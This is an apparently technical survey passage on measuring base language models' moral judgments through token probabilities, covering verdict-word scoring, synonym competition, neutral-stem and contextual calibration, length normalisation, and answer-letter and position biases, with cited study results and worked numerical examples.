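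Kauf and colleagues filled in all four cells of such a table for Mistral, though for plausibility instead of morality. On pairs like the nanny and the boy, the base model scored 82% by sentence probability and 63% when asked which sentence was more plausible. Tuning lowered the first score to 73% and raised the second to 84%. When the researchers asked about each sentence separately, base Mistral got 14% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, as can happen when a model favors "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. If moral questions behave similarly, a choice test would underestimate what base Mistral has learned about morality.

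There is some evidence that base models can make moral choices. Liga and colleagues showed their 14 models pairs of short phrases, labelled Option A and Option B, and ended each prompt with "I choose Option". The median model scored the better phrase's letter higher in 90% of pairs. That median covers base and tuned models together and includes pairs that differ in prudence or manners. The phrases were also much simpler than the stories, with contrasts such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Still, giving a base model a prompt to complete seems to avoid much of the difficulty that a direct question creates.

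Another experiment by Leteno and colleagues shows how easily the likelihoods change. They trained base Mistral on pairs of actions with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of one text in a pair relative to the other. Training on 84 pairs visibly shifted the model's preferences on unseen stories. After 840 pairs, it gave the moral action the higher likelihood almost every time, or the immoral one if the researchers had rewarded that instead. The experiment doesn't settle whether the base model already distinguished the two kinds of action and only had to learn which to make more likely, or whether the 840 labeled pairs taught it some of the distinction.

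### Direct probabilities and questions about language

The view that researchers should measure probabilities instead of asking questions comes largely from work on grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches on six models. Three were small instruction-tuned models from Google's Flan-T5 family, and three were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Only one, an early GPT-3 model, was close to a base model.

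In the direct condition, the researchers gave a model ordinary text, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". In the other condition, they quoted the text inside a question, such as one about which word was most likely to come next. They scored the answers by probability too, so the study compares two kinds of text and involves no sampling.

Hu and Levy ran four experiments:

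- In the first, the model had to predict the last word of a sentence.
- The second asked it to choose between a plausible and an implausible last word, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
- The third tested whether it could tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one when the question showed only one of them.
- In the fourth, the question showed both sentences and asked which was better.

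Measuring probabilities directly gave the best result in nearly every case. The exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did comparatively well when asked to choose between two last words. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences. The two kinds of measurement also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. In a small test in Mandarin, however, GPT-3.5 did better when asked, picking the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time, compared with 60% by direct probability.

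Hu and Levy used no solved examples in their prompts, and they acknowledge that such examples might improve the answers. A larger follow-up, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), tested 21 models, many of them base models, on about 1,050 sentence pairs. The models had 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Those with fewer than 70 billion did better when scored by direct probability, and larger ones did better when asked. Both approaches were accurate overall but agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They therefore made many of their mistakes on different pairs.

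Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer may only mean that the model misinterpreted the question or the answer format, and this applies equally to moral judgments.

The preference for direct measurement doesn't carry over so simply from grammar to moral judgments. The two sentences in a well-matched grammar pair convey the same message, so the difference in their probabilities reflects the grammatical error. Descriptions of two actions convey different messages, so comparing their probabilities leaves no separate measure of whether either action is right.

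Evaluative words are also more central to moral knowledge than to knowledge of grammar. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could know the structure of English without having seen the word "grammatical", and would then fail any question that used it. A model that had never seen "wrong" or a synonym might still predict that people get angry at thieves, but it would lack part of what researchers usually mean by moral knowledge, which includes knowing what people condemn. A moral test can therefore reasonably require a model to use such words.

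### Verdicts that complete a sentence

The closest moral equivalent of comparing "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is to compare two verdicts after the same action:

log P("Ignoring the call is wrong") − log P("Ignoring the call is fine")
= log P("wrong" | "Ignoring the call is") − log P("fine" | "Ignoring the call is")

The probability of the shared opening cancels, so it no longer matters how often people write about ignored calls. The result depends on what people write once they have started to judge an ignored call. Reporting bias can still affect it, since people seldom write that an ordinary action is fine. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing the scores of two actions, which removes any preference for "wrong" that is the same for both.

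Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used verdicts of this kind with five pairs of opposing phrases, including "morally good" and "morally bad". On 100 topics that English speakers had rated, the scores of the smallest GPT-2 correlated with the human ratings at 0.80. This base model has 117 million parameters, far fewer than Mistral, whose action likelihoods were at chance on Moral Stories. The materials differ, but the comparison suggests that poor results from action likelihoods are weak evidence about a model's moral knowledge.

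Agreement was much weaker when Ramezani and Xu added country names and compared the scores with answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The correlation was 0.21 for a larger GPT-2. They also tested a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with both verdicts and multiple-choice questions. The verdicts gave a slightly higher correlation with the World Values Survey (0.41 compared with 0.35), but the questions gave a higher correlation with a Pew Research Center survey (0.66 compared with 0.50).

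Small changes in the verdict sentence can alter the result. When Ramezani and Xu replaced "In [Country] getting a divorce is" with "People in [Country] believe getting a divorce is", agreement with the surveys dropped substantially. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) reports mostly negative correlations between survey answers and the scores of four pretrained models, and finds that the choice of moral words had a substantial effect.

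The score also depends on which tokens the formula includes. Ramezani and Xu scored only the last token of each phrase. For "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", this compares how likely "justifiable" is after each adverb and leaves out the probabilities of "always" and "never", the words that express the judgment. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), which uses the same pair, sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase.

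### Moral verdicts and other evaluations

A verdict score can agree with people's moral judgments without measuring anything specifically moral, because the model might only be predicting whether a writer would speak well or badly of something. Liga and colleagues investigated this by looking for the components inside a model that produce its verdicts.

They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens and kept 227 after five annotators had judged them. In 80 pairs the difference is moral. In 107 it concerns another norm, such as prudence, manners, taste or sound reasoning. For example, one pair is "Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it" and "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it". In the other 40, one thing or situation is better than another but the difference isn't about anyone's conduct, as with a harvest after steady rain and a harvest after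 drought. The prompts ended in either "is morally" or just "is".

To locate the components, the researchers ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair but replaced one attention head's output with that head's output on the better phrase. An attention head is a part of the model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. If the verdict changed, that head had helped to produce it. The researchers used this method to select ten heads for each model on an earlier set of moral pairs, then tested those heads on the new pairs.

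These heads did not account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, which suggests that they aren't dedicated to morality. Averaged over the 14 models, the share on moral pairs divided by the share on the other pairs was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. When the prompt included "morally", disabling the ten heads removed 23% of the typical model's preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on the other pairs. The same heads thus contribute to a model's judgments about both cruelty and careless reasoning.

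The researchers also looked for moral features by training sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones responded mainly to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases with the same ending. On moral phrases without the word, their activity was 1% to 33% of its level with the word. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about attention heads, because the autoencoders captured little of what distinguished the two phrases in a pair.

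The models had information about which norm was at stake. When a prompt showed five examples and then ended in "is a matter of", they identified the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. This information influenced the verdicts slightly. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing the part of the internal state associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2% to 11%.

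The verdict scores are similarly mixed. The table gives the median difference between the scores of the better and the worse phrase, where the largest possible difference is 2.

| End of the prompt | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms | Descriptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| "is" | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Without "morally", the models separated good harvests from bad ones almost as strongly as kindness from cruelty. Adding the word widened the difference for moral pairs and narrowed but didn't eliminate the difference for descriptive ones. The score therefore measures whether a model predicts praise or criticism in general, and adding "morally" shifts that prediction toward moral matters. Some of that shift may occur because "morally" reads more naturally after a moral phrase.

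A model can do well on many moral test sets just by telling good things from bad ones. Liga and colleagues also scored 400 short ETHICS scenarios, half labeled acceptable and half unacceptable. They measured how often a randomly chosen acceptable scenario scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The median over the models was 89% to 93%, depending on the prompt, and no model fell below 73%. So base models associate common wrongs with disapproving words. But a model that couldn't distinguish wrong actions from other bad ones might also score well, because the test doesn't include actions that are unwise or unlucky without being wrong.

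Pairs that change only who suffers the harm are a stricter test. The researchers wrote 23 such comparisons. One compared the difference between fastening and not fastening "your child's seatbelt" with the same difference for "your own seatbelt". They tested each of the 14 models with and without "morally" in the prompt. Harm to others scored as significantly worse than harm to oneself in 11 of these 28 combinations, and the opposite result appeared in none. The other 17 showed no clear difference, so verdict scores captured this moral distinction much less reliably than the difference between good and bad.

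Choosing between options also seems to rely on partly different components from completing a verdict. In 10 of the 14 models, disabling the ten heads weakened the preference in moral pairs more than disabling any of 20 random sets of heads did when the verdict prompts included "morally". This was true of only six models when they chose between Option A and Option B. A researcher who switches from verdicts to choices may therefore be testing a somewhat different process, even if accuracy is similar.

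## Synonyms, word frequency and answer length

A verdict score also depends on which words represent each verdict. A model may give "wrong" a low probability even when condemnation is likely, because "cruel" or "not okay" is a more likely way to express it. Common words and short answers also tend to score well after almost any scenario.

Strings with the same meaning split the available probability, which lowers the score of the one string that the researcher measures. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is which nation in North America has the most people. GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", a rare way to write the correct answer.

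The same problem affects moral verdicts. If writers usually approve of an act with the word "fine" but condemn it in a dozen ways, comparing "fine" with "wrong" favors approval.

### Dividing by the probability after a neutral stem

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stem, a short text that calls for the same kind of answer but leaves out the question:

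score(a) = P(a | x) / P(a | n)

Here a is the answer, x is the full prompt and n is the neutral stem. The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the answer is after the full prompt than after the neutral stem. For questions about causes, the stem was just "because".

In an invented example, the full prompt describes a moral scenario and ends with "Most people would call that". The stem is that ending alone.

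| Answer | Probability after the scenario | Probability after the stem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "justified" | 0.030 | 0.030 | 1.0 |
| "wrong" | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2.0 |

The scenario doubles the probability of "wrong" and leaves the probability of "justified" unchanged. "Justified" is still the more probable answer, so it is the verdict if we compare probabilities alone. If we instead divide each word's probability with the scenario by its probability without it, the verdict is "wrong".

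The correction assumes that each word keeps the same share of its verdict's probability. Suppose "wrong" accounts for a fifth of all condemnation in both contexts. The total probability of condemnation is then 0.10 after the scenario and 0.05 after the stem, so the ratio is 2.0 for both "wrong" and the total. But if the scenario is about a playground bully, "mean" may account for much of the condemnation. The score of "wrong" then hardly rises, and the corrected score doesn't reflect the change. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that the ratio is not guaranteed to select the same answer as the total over all synonyms.

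Dividing by the stem probability also removes any general expectation about the answer. Suppose "wrong" has a probability of 0.06 after a scenario and 0.03 after the stem alone, while "justified" has 0.03 and 0.01. The ratios are 2.0 and 3.0, so the corrected verdict is "justified", although "wrong" is twice as likely after the scenario. This overcorrects if "wrong" is likely after the stem because most acts that people judge are wrong, and the test has a similar mix. The correction is appropriate if "wrong" is simply the more common word, or if the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong acts. The four probabilities don't show which case applies. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the general problem as a penalty on popular answers, those that fit many questions.

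Very rare answers can also score highest by accident. If the probability of "blameworthy" rises from 0.00001 to 0.00004, its ratio of 4.0 is higher than the 2.0 of "wrong" in the first example, even though "wrong" is 500 times as likely.

When every question has the same two answers, as in many moral tests, the correction only moves a threshold:

log score(wrong) − log score(justified)
= log [P(wrong | x) / P(justified | x)] − log [P(wrong | n) / P(justified | n)]

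The last term doesn't depend on the scenario. In the first example it is log(0.010/0.030), or −1.10, so the corrected verdict is "wrong" whenever "wrong" has more than a third of the probability of "justified". The correction keeps the scenarios in the same order, from most to least condemned, so it can change accuracy a great deal without changing the rank correlation with human ratings. Content-free calibration, a related method for removing label bias, shifts the threshold in a similar way.

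### How well the correction works

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on eight base models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, using 16 test sets, none of them about morality. It had the best or tied-best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. The task closest to moral judgment was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On this task, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 54.5% by plain probability, barely above chance, and 80.0% after the correction. The two possible answers are the same for every review, so the correction only shifts the threshold between them, and the uncorrected scores must already have separated good reviews from bad ones fairly well.

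The correction lowered scores on some other sets. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and its wrong endings are often strange in themselves, so the probability of an ending on its own is useful evidence. Dividing by that probability lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 57.6% to 53.5%. The same model's score fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions with many stock answers.

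By Bayes' rule, the ratio ranks the answers by P(x | a), the probability of the question given the answer. The researchers used this to eliminate competition on COPA, a test of causes and effects, by putting each candidate answer first and scoring the same string after it. For example, they compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". In the original order, rewriting "it was 3 AM" as "it was 3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20. In the reversed order, the score for "the bar closed" stayed at about −12. A moral version could score the same scenario after "The following was wrong:" and after "The following was fine:".

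The team concluded that competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse than the correction, but their accuracy figures support this less clearly. If competition was holding plain scoring back, reversing the order should have helped, yet accuracy rose for only four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three. The largest GPT-3 model scored 85.2% in the original order, 83.6% in the reversed order and 89.2% with the correction. The researchers suggest that the original sentences read more naturally, which would hide some of the benefit of reversing them.

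### When competition can change the verdict

A gain in accuracy can have several causes, so Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to rule out competition on a single question. Their test starts by adding up the probabilities of all the listed answers. Whatever remains is the most that unlisted synonyms could have taken. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, competition cannot change the choice:

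1 − Σₐ P(a | x) < P(a₁ | x) − P(a₂ | x)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two most likely answers. In the paper's example, someone wants to get into water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other answers. Even if those were all synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45.

With two answers, the condition reduces to P(a₁ | x) > 0.5. If a model assigns 0.20 to "wrong" and 0.05 to "okay" for a moral scenario, the condition fails, because the remaining 0.75 could include enough probability on other approving words to reverse the verdict. A failure doesn't prove that competition reversed the verdict, since the remainder may be on words that express no judgment.

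Base models rarely pass this test unless the prompt lists the answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested Meta's OPT 30B and two GPT-3 base models, curie and davinci, on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject. When the prompt had one solved example and no list of options, at most 3% of the questions passed for any model. When the prompt listed the options with letters and the researchers scored the letters, 78% to 88% passed.

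The next table shows what happened to accuracy. Each cell gives the average total probability of the listed answers, followed by the accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Type | Options not shown | Options shown with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | Base | 2.5%, 33.9% | 97.9%, 27.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | Base | 2.6%, 34.2% | 98.5%, 26.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | Base | 4.4%, 38.5% | 98.7%, 41.2% |
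| Flan-T5 XXL | Instruction-tuned | 3.4%, 34.2% | 99.4%, 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | 4.9%, 47.5% | 99.9%, 65.3% |

Showing the options made competition almost impossible in every model, yet the accuracy of OPT and curie fell close to chance. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five options, OPT dropped from 57.4% to 18.4%, and davinci from 63.5% to 48.3%. The weaker models may have failed to match options to their letters, which the lettered format also requires.

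The total probability a model assigns to the answer options depends mostly on whether the prompt lists them. When the researchers listed the MMLU options without any question or solved example, the total rose from 0% to 67% on average. Adding a question raised the total by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12. A high total therefore shows that a model is following the answer format, but is weak evidence that it will choose the correct answer.

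Correcting with a neutral stem raised davinci's MMLU accuracy from 38.5% to 41.8% when the prompt left out the answer options, but lowered it from 41.2% to 28.8% when the prompt listed them with letters. For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving the options out and applying the correction. However, every question in their tests had its own options, and they note that solved examples may have a larger effect on tests that repeat the same answers, as many moral tests do.

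### Adding up synonyms

A more direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of many synonyms, as Liga and colleagues did with two lists of 14 words. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to logical conditions. A researcher writes a condition on the model's predictions, and the method computes the total probability of the outcomes that satisfy it. The researcher still has to decide which words the condition covers.

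That decision can determine the measured judgment. In another invented example, a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.06, "cruel" 0.05, "unacceptable" 0.01, "fine" 0.07 and "okay" 0.03.

| Condemning words | Approving words | Totals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | fine | 0.06 and 0.07 | Approval |
| wrong, cruel | fine, okay | 0.11 and 0.10 | Condemnation |
| wrong, unacceptable | fine, okay | 0.07 and 0.10 | Approval |

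Both longer comparisons use two words on each side, so giving each verdict the same number of words doesn't make the lists fair. A list's coverage also changes with the scenario. "Cruel" fits mistreating a dog but not tax fraud, so a list without it would miss more of the condemnation in the dog scenario.

Words on the two lists can also share a first token. If a tokenizer splits both "unethical" and "understandable" after "un", a researcher who scores only the first token would count some excuses as condemnation.

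Spacing and capital letters also create variants: "wrong", "Wrong" and "wrong" with a space before it can be different tokens. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) handles these variants by using consistent formatting and leading spaces in the prompt, and applies no numerical correction. This keeps more of the probability on the expected spelling but doesn't account for synonyms. To check whether the chosen words favor one verdict, a researcher can compute both totals after a neutral stem, or remove one word at a time and see whether the verdicts change.

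### Opposed word pairs

Studies of moral attitudes across countries usually average over pairs of opposites. Ramezani and Xu compute

score(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ [log P(aᵢ | x) − log P(bᵢ | x)]

Here x is the opening of a verdict sentence, aᵢ is the favorable phrase in pair i, bᵢ is its opposite, and K is the number of pairs, which is five in Ramezani and Xu's study. A positive score means that the favorable phrases are more likely on average. Ramezani and Xu score only the last token of each phrase. If a tokenizer split "unethical" into "un" and "ethical", they would measure only the probability of "ethical" after "un", which is high whatever the topic.

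Averaging the differences in log probability gives every word pair the same weight, however rare its words are. Suppose "right" has a probability of 0.04 and "wrong" 0.02, while "ethical" has 0.0001 and "unethical" 0.0004. The differences are 0.69 and −1.39, so the average is −0.35 and the score is unfavorable. Adding up the probabilities instead favors approval, 0.0401 to 0.0204, because the common words dominate the sum.

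*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* uses the same five pairs and reports each one separately. It tests the base models GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2 and the instruction-tuned model BLOOMZ. The table shows how the smallest GPT-2 and Qwen2-0.5B correlate with the World Values Survey (WVS) and the Pew survey on sentences that begin "In [Country]".

| Word pair | GPT-2, WVS | GPT-2, Pew | Qwen2, WVS | Qwen2, Pew |
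|---|---|---|---|---|
| always / never justifiable | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| right / wrong | 0.09 | −0.34 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| morally good / morally bad | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| ethically right / ethically wrong | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| ethical / unethical | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.18 | −0.38 |

No word pair is reliably the best. "Ethical" and "unethical" gave the lowest Pew correlation for both of these models but the highest, 0.30, for the smallest OPT model. A researcher who tried only one pair could have reached very different conclusions about these models depending on which pair they chose. The correlation for the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ also varied by pair, from −0.07 to 0.36 on the World Values Survey.

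Averaging the five pairs doesn't guarantee a stable result either. For GPT-2 Large, Ramezani and Xu found correlations of 0.21 with the World Values Survey and 0.47 with the Pew survey. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* reports −0.03 and −0.23 for the same model and word pairs, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.01 and −0.26. The studies describe the score in slightly different ways, and the two later ones counted missing World Values Survey answers as zeros, which may have distorted the human averages. The correlations vary too much between studies to show how much GPT-2 has learned about moral attitudes in different countries.

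Mohammadi and colleagues also compared base models with instruction-tuned ones. GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion parameters, had a correlation of −0.08 with the World Values Survey, while GPT-4o reached 0.50. But they asked GPT-4o for a numerical rating instead of scoring word pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of method.

Both later studies rescale each model's scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest 1. This leaves the correlations unchanged but moves the zero point. A positive score means only that a topic is above the midpoint between the model's lowest and highest scores, and the unfavorable phrases may still be more likely than the favorable ones. The rescaled scores therefore can't support the conclusion in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* that the models treat most topics as acceptable.

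Scores from word pairs can agree well with surveys when the model is instruction-tuned. *EvalMORAAL*, which tested 20 such models and no base models, reports correlations of 0.58 to 0.82 with the World Values Survey. It replaced two of the original pairs with "acceptable"/"unacceptable" and "moral"/"immoral". Asking the model to reason briefly and then give a rating raised the correlation for every model, by 0.10 on average.

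When a company didn't provide log-probabilities, the researchers estimated them from 20 sampled tokens. They added 1 to the count of each word and 2 to the number of samples, so two words that never appeared would each get a probability of 1/22. The score for that pair would be zero even if one word were ten times as likely as the other. This method would be especially weak for base models, which often give verdict words little probability.

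### Total, per-token and per-byte scores

Long answers tend to have low total probabilities, so researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, defines both a total and a per-token score for comparing two sentences. Researchers can also divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter or space takes one byte.

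The three rules can select three different answers. In the example below, "not wrong" has a probability of 0.06, "wrong" has 0.10 and "unacceptable" has 0.03. "Not wrong" has two tokens, and the other two answers have one each. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Answer | Bytes | Total | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 5 | **−2.30** | −2.30 | −0.46 |
| "not wrong" | 9 | −2.81 | **−1.41** | −0.31 |
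| "unacceptable" | 12 | −3.51 | −3.51 | **−0.29** |

Under the per-token rule, the model's answer is that the narrator did nothing wrong, while the other two rules give the opposite answer. The difference matters in practice because the prompts for ETHICS use "wrong" and "not wrong" as labels. If "wrong" is fairly likely after "not", the second token raises the per-token average for "not wrong", even though the whole answer is less likely than "wrong".

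A per-byte score doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text, which makes it easier to compare models with different tokenizers. But it favors long words, as the example shows. Neither average is the probability of a judgment, so the frequencies of sampled answers would not converge to either one.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest two reasons why per-token scores nevertheless often work. Models may leave a little too much probability on irrelevant tokens at every step, which penalizes long answers more. Tokenizers also tend to produce tokens of roughly similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer is a rough measure of how rare it is. Dividing by length would then partly correct for rarity, as dividing by the answer's probability after a neutral stem does.

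The effect of per-token scoring depends on the test. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2% but lowered accuracy on ARC Easy from 73.5% to 67.0%. Accuracy also fell on TREC, which asks a model to sort questions into fixed categories, from 47.2% to 25.4%.

Length correction can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. With the adjustments that Leteno and colleagues tried, comparing the likelihoods of moral and immoral actions still gave results close to chance. Single-token verdicts avoid the length problem for total and per-token scores, because the two are then equal. The choice between these scores can easily go unnoticed, as in *EvalMORAAL*, where the main text describes an average over tokens and the appendix describes a sum. The two agree for "right" and "wrong" if each is one token, but they can differ for "acceptable" and "unacceptable"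 if a tokenizer splits only the longer word.

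## Biases toward particular answer words and positions

Even when the answer set is complete and the answers are equally long, a model can have label bias, a preference for an answer word, letter or position that doesn't depend on the content of the question. For example, a model that answers "No" 80% of the time to both "Was that wrong?" and "Was that okay?" will look lenient on the first question and harsh on the second.

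### Five kinds of label bias

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three biases in the base models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models favored answers that are common in pretraining data (common-token bias), answers that appear often among the prompt's examples (majority-label bias), and answers that appear near the end of the prompt (recency bias). Two other biases arise when the prompt lists the possible answers. Option-letter bias is a preference for a particular letter, such as A, and printed-position bias is a preference for a particular place in the list.

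| Bias | What the model favors | Moral example |
|---|---|---|
| Common-token | A word that is frequent in its training data | It says "No" to both "Was it wrong to read the diary?" and "Was it okay to read the diary?" |
| Majority-label | The most frequent answer among the solved examples | Three of four examples end in "Yes", so it says "Yes, that was wrong" about returning a wallet |
| Recency | The answer in the latest examples | The last two examples end in "No", so it says "No" about a theft |
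| Option-letter | A particular letter | It picks A when A means "Yes, wrong" and again when A means "No, not wrong" |
| Printed-position | An option in a particular place | It says "Yes" after "Answer yes or no" but "No" after "Answer no or yes" |

All five can produce the same mistaken "No", so a researcher has to change one feature at a time to find the cause. If the model still outputs "No" when the prompt has no solved examples, majority-label and recency bias can't be the cause. If it outputs "No" for both a question and its opposite, whichever order the options are listed in, the word itself is the likely cause.

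GPT-3 had a large common-token bias. On a test that asked it to sort texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how often the topic's name appeared on the web.

The label of the last example in a prompt can influence a model's answer more than the most common label does. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues tested labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Newer models may instead shift away from the latest label. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found this in Qwen2.5 models when the prompt had only a few examples, though the effect faded with more examples.

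### Option letters and printed positions

Base models can strongly favor particular answer letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-30B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter being the correct answer to 250 of them. The model chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%.

They also moved all the correct answers to one letter and measured accuracy on the whole test, with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

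| Model | Type | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Base | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Falcon-40B | Base | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

LLaMA-30B's score rose or fell by more than ten points depending on the position of the correct answers. Falcon still had a position preference after instruction tuning, scoring best with all the correct answers at C before tuning and at D afterwards. Moral Scenarios uses the same four letters, so such a preference can raise or lower a model's score regardless of what the model has learned about morality. If the options always come in the same order, a model that prefers A also favors one particular pair of verdicts.

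The letter A usually labels the first option, so these results don't show whether the letter or the position matters. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, hardly changed the bias in most cases, while removing the letters usually reduced it. They concluded that letters were the main cause. However, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and removing the letters slightly increased Llama 2 70B's bias on two of three tests.

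*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) describes the shuffling evidence as inconclusive because the effect varied so much between models. The study replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, but the models still favored some symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. Position and letter therefore both seem to matter, in proportions that depend on the model.

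The order of the options can sway a base model's choice even when the options have moral significance. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, had models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The prompts labeled the two actions A and B and told the model whether to put its own gain or the common gain first. Base Llama-3-8B mainly followed the order in which the prompt introduced the labels. Its instruction-tuned version followed the order and the stated priority about equally. A researcher who tried only one order could have mistaken the base model's response to label order for selfishness or generosity.

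Asking each question with the options in different orders helps remove the bias. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 when A means "wrong" and B means "fine", and 0.6 when the meanings are swapped. "Wrong" then gets 0.7 before the swap and 0.4 after it, for an average of 0.55. The model favors "wrong" only slightly, and the 0.7 came mostly from its preference for A.

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, treats the observed odds as the product of a letter preference L and a judgment J. In this example,

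0.7/0.3 = L × J and 0.6/0.4 = L / J

so L is about 1.87 in favor of A and J about 1.25 in favor of "wrong", which corresponds to a probability of 0.56. PriDe estimates the letter preference by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and then removes it from the rest. It needs no correct answers. It does assume that the preference carries over from one question to the next.

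With two options, reversing the order once cancels a constant letter preference. With four, it may not, because reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference for A and D over B and C remains. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested this by adding known letter preferences to models' scores on MMLU. Combining the original and reversed orders removed a preference that ran from front to back, but left one for A and D almost intact. PriDe largely removed every pattern tested.

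### Contextual calibration

Calibration corrects answer probabilities by an estimate of the model's label bias. Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, which estimates the bias by replacing the question with an input that is supposed to have no content. A moral version could use this prompt:

> Action: I returned a lost wallet. Wrong? No
>
> Action: I read my roommate's diary. Wrong? Yes
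>
> Action: N/A. Wrong?

The calculation has four steps, illustrated here with invented numbers:

1. Score "Yes" and "No" after the "N/A" prompt and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.30 and "No" 0.70.
2. Replace "N/A" with a real action, such as feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat, and score the answers again. Suppose "Yes" now gets 0.45 and "No" 0.55.
3. Divide each probability from step 2 by the matching one from step 1. This gives 0.45/0.30 = 1.50 for "Yes" and 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 for "No".
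4. Rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.66 for "Yes" and 0.34 for "No".

The verdict changes from "not wrong" to "wrong". A "Yes" probability of 0.30, instead of 0.50, is now enough for an action to be judged wrong. Contextual calibration uses the same arithmetic as the neutral stem but keeps the solved examples in the prompt, so its estimate includes majority-label and recency bias.

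In the original experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty input and a placeholder for a hidden word. Without solved examples, the largest version of GPT-3 improved from 43.9% to 73.9% accuracy at classifying news. With eight examples, the smallest version improved from 54.0% to 82.0% at classifying film reviews. Accuracy occasionally fell, usually slightly.

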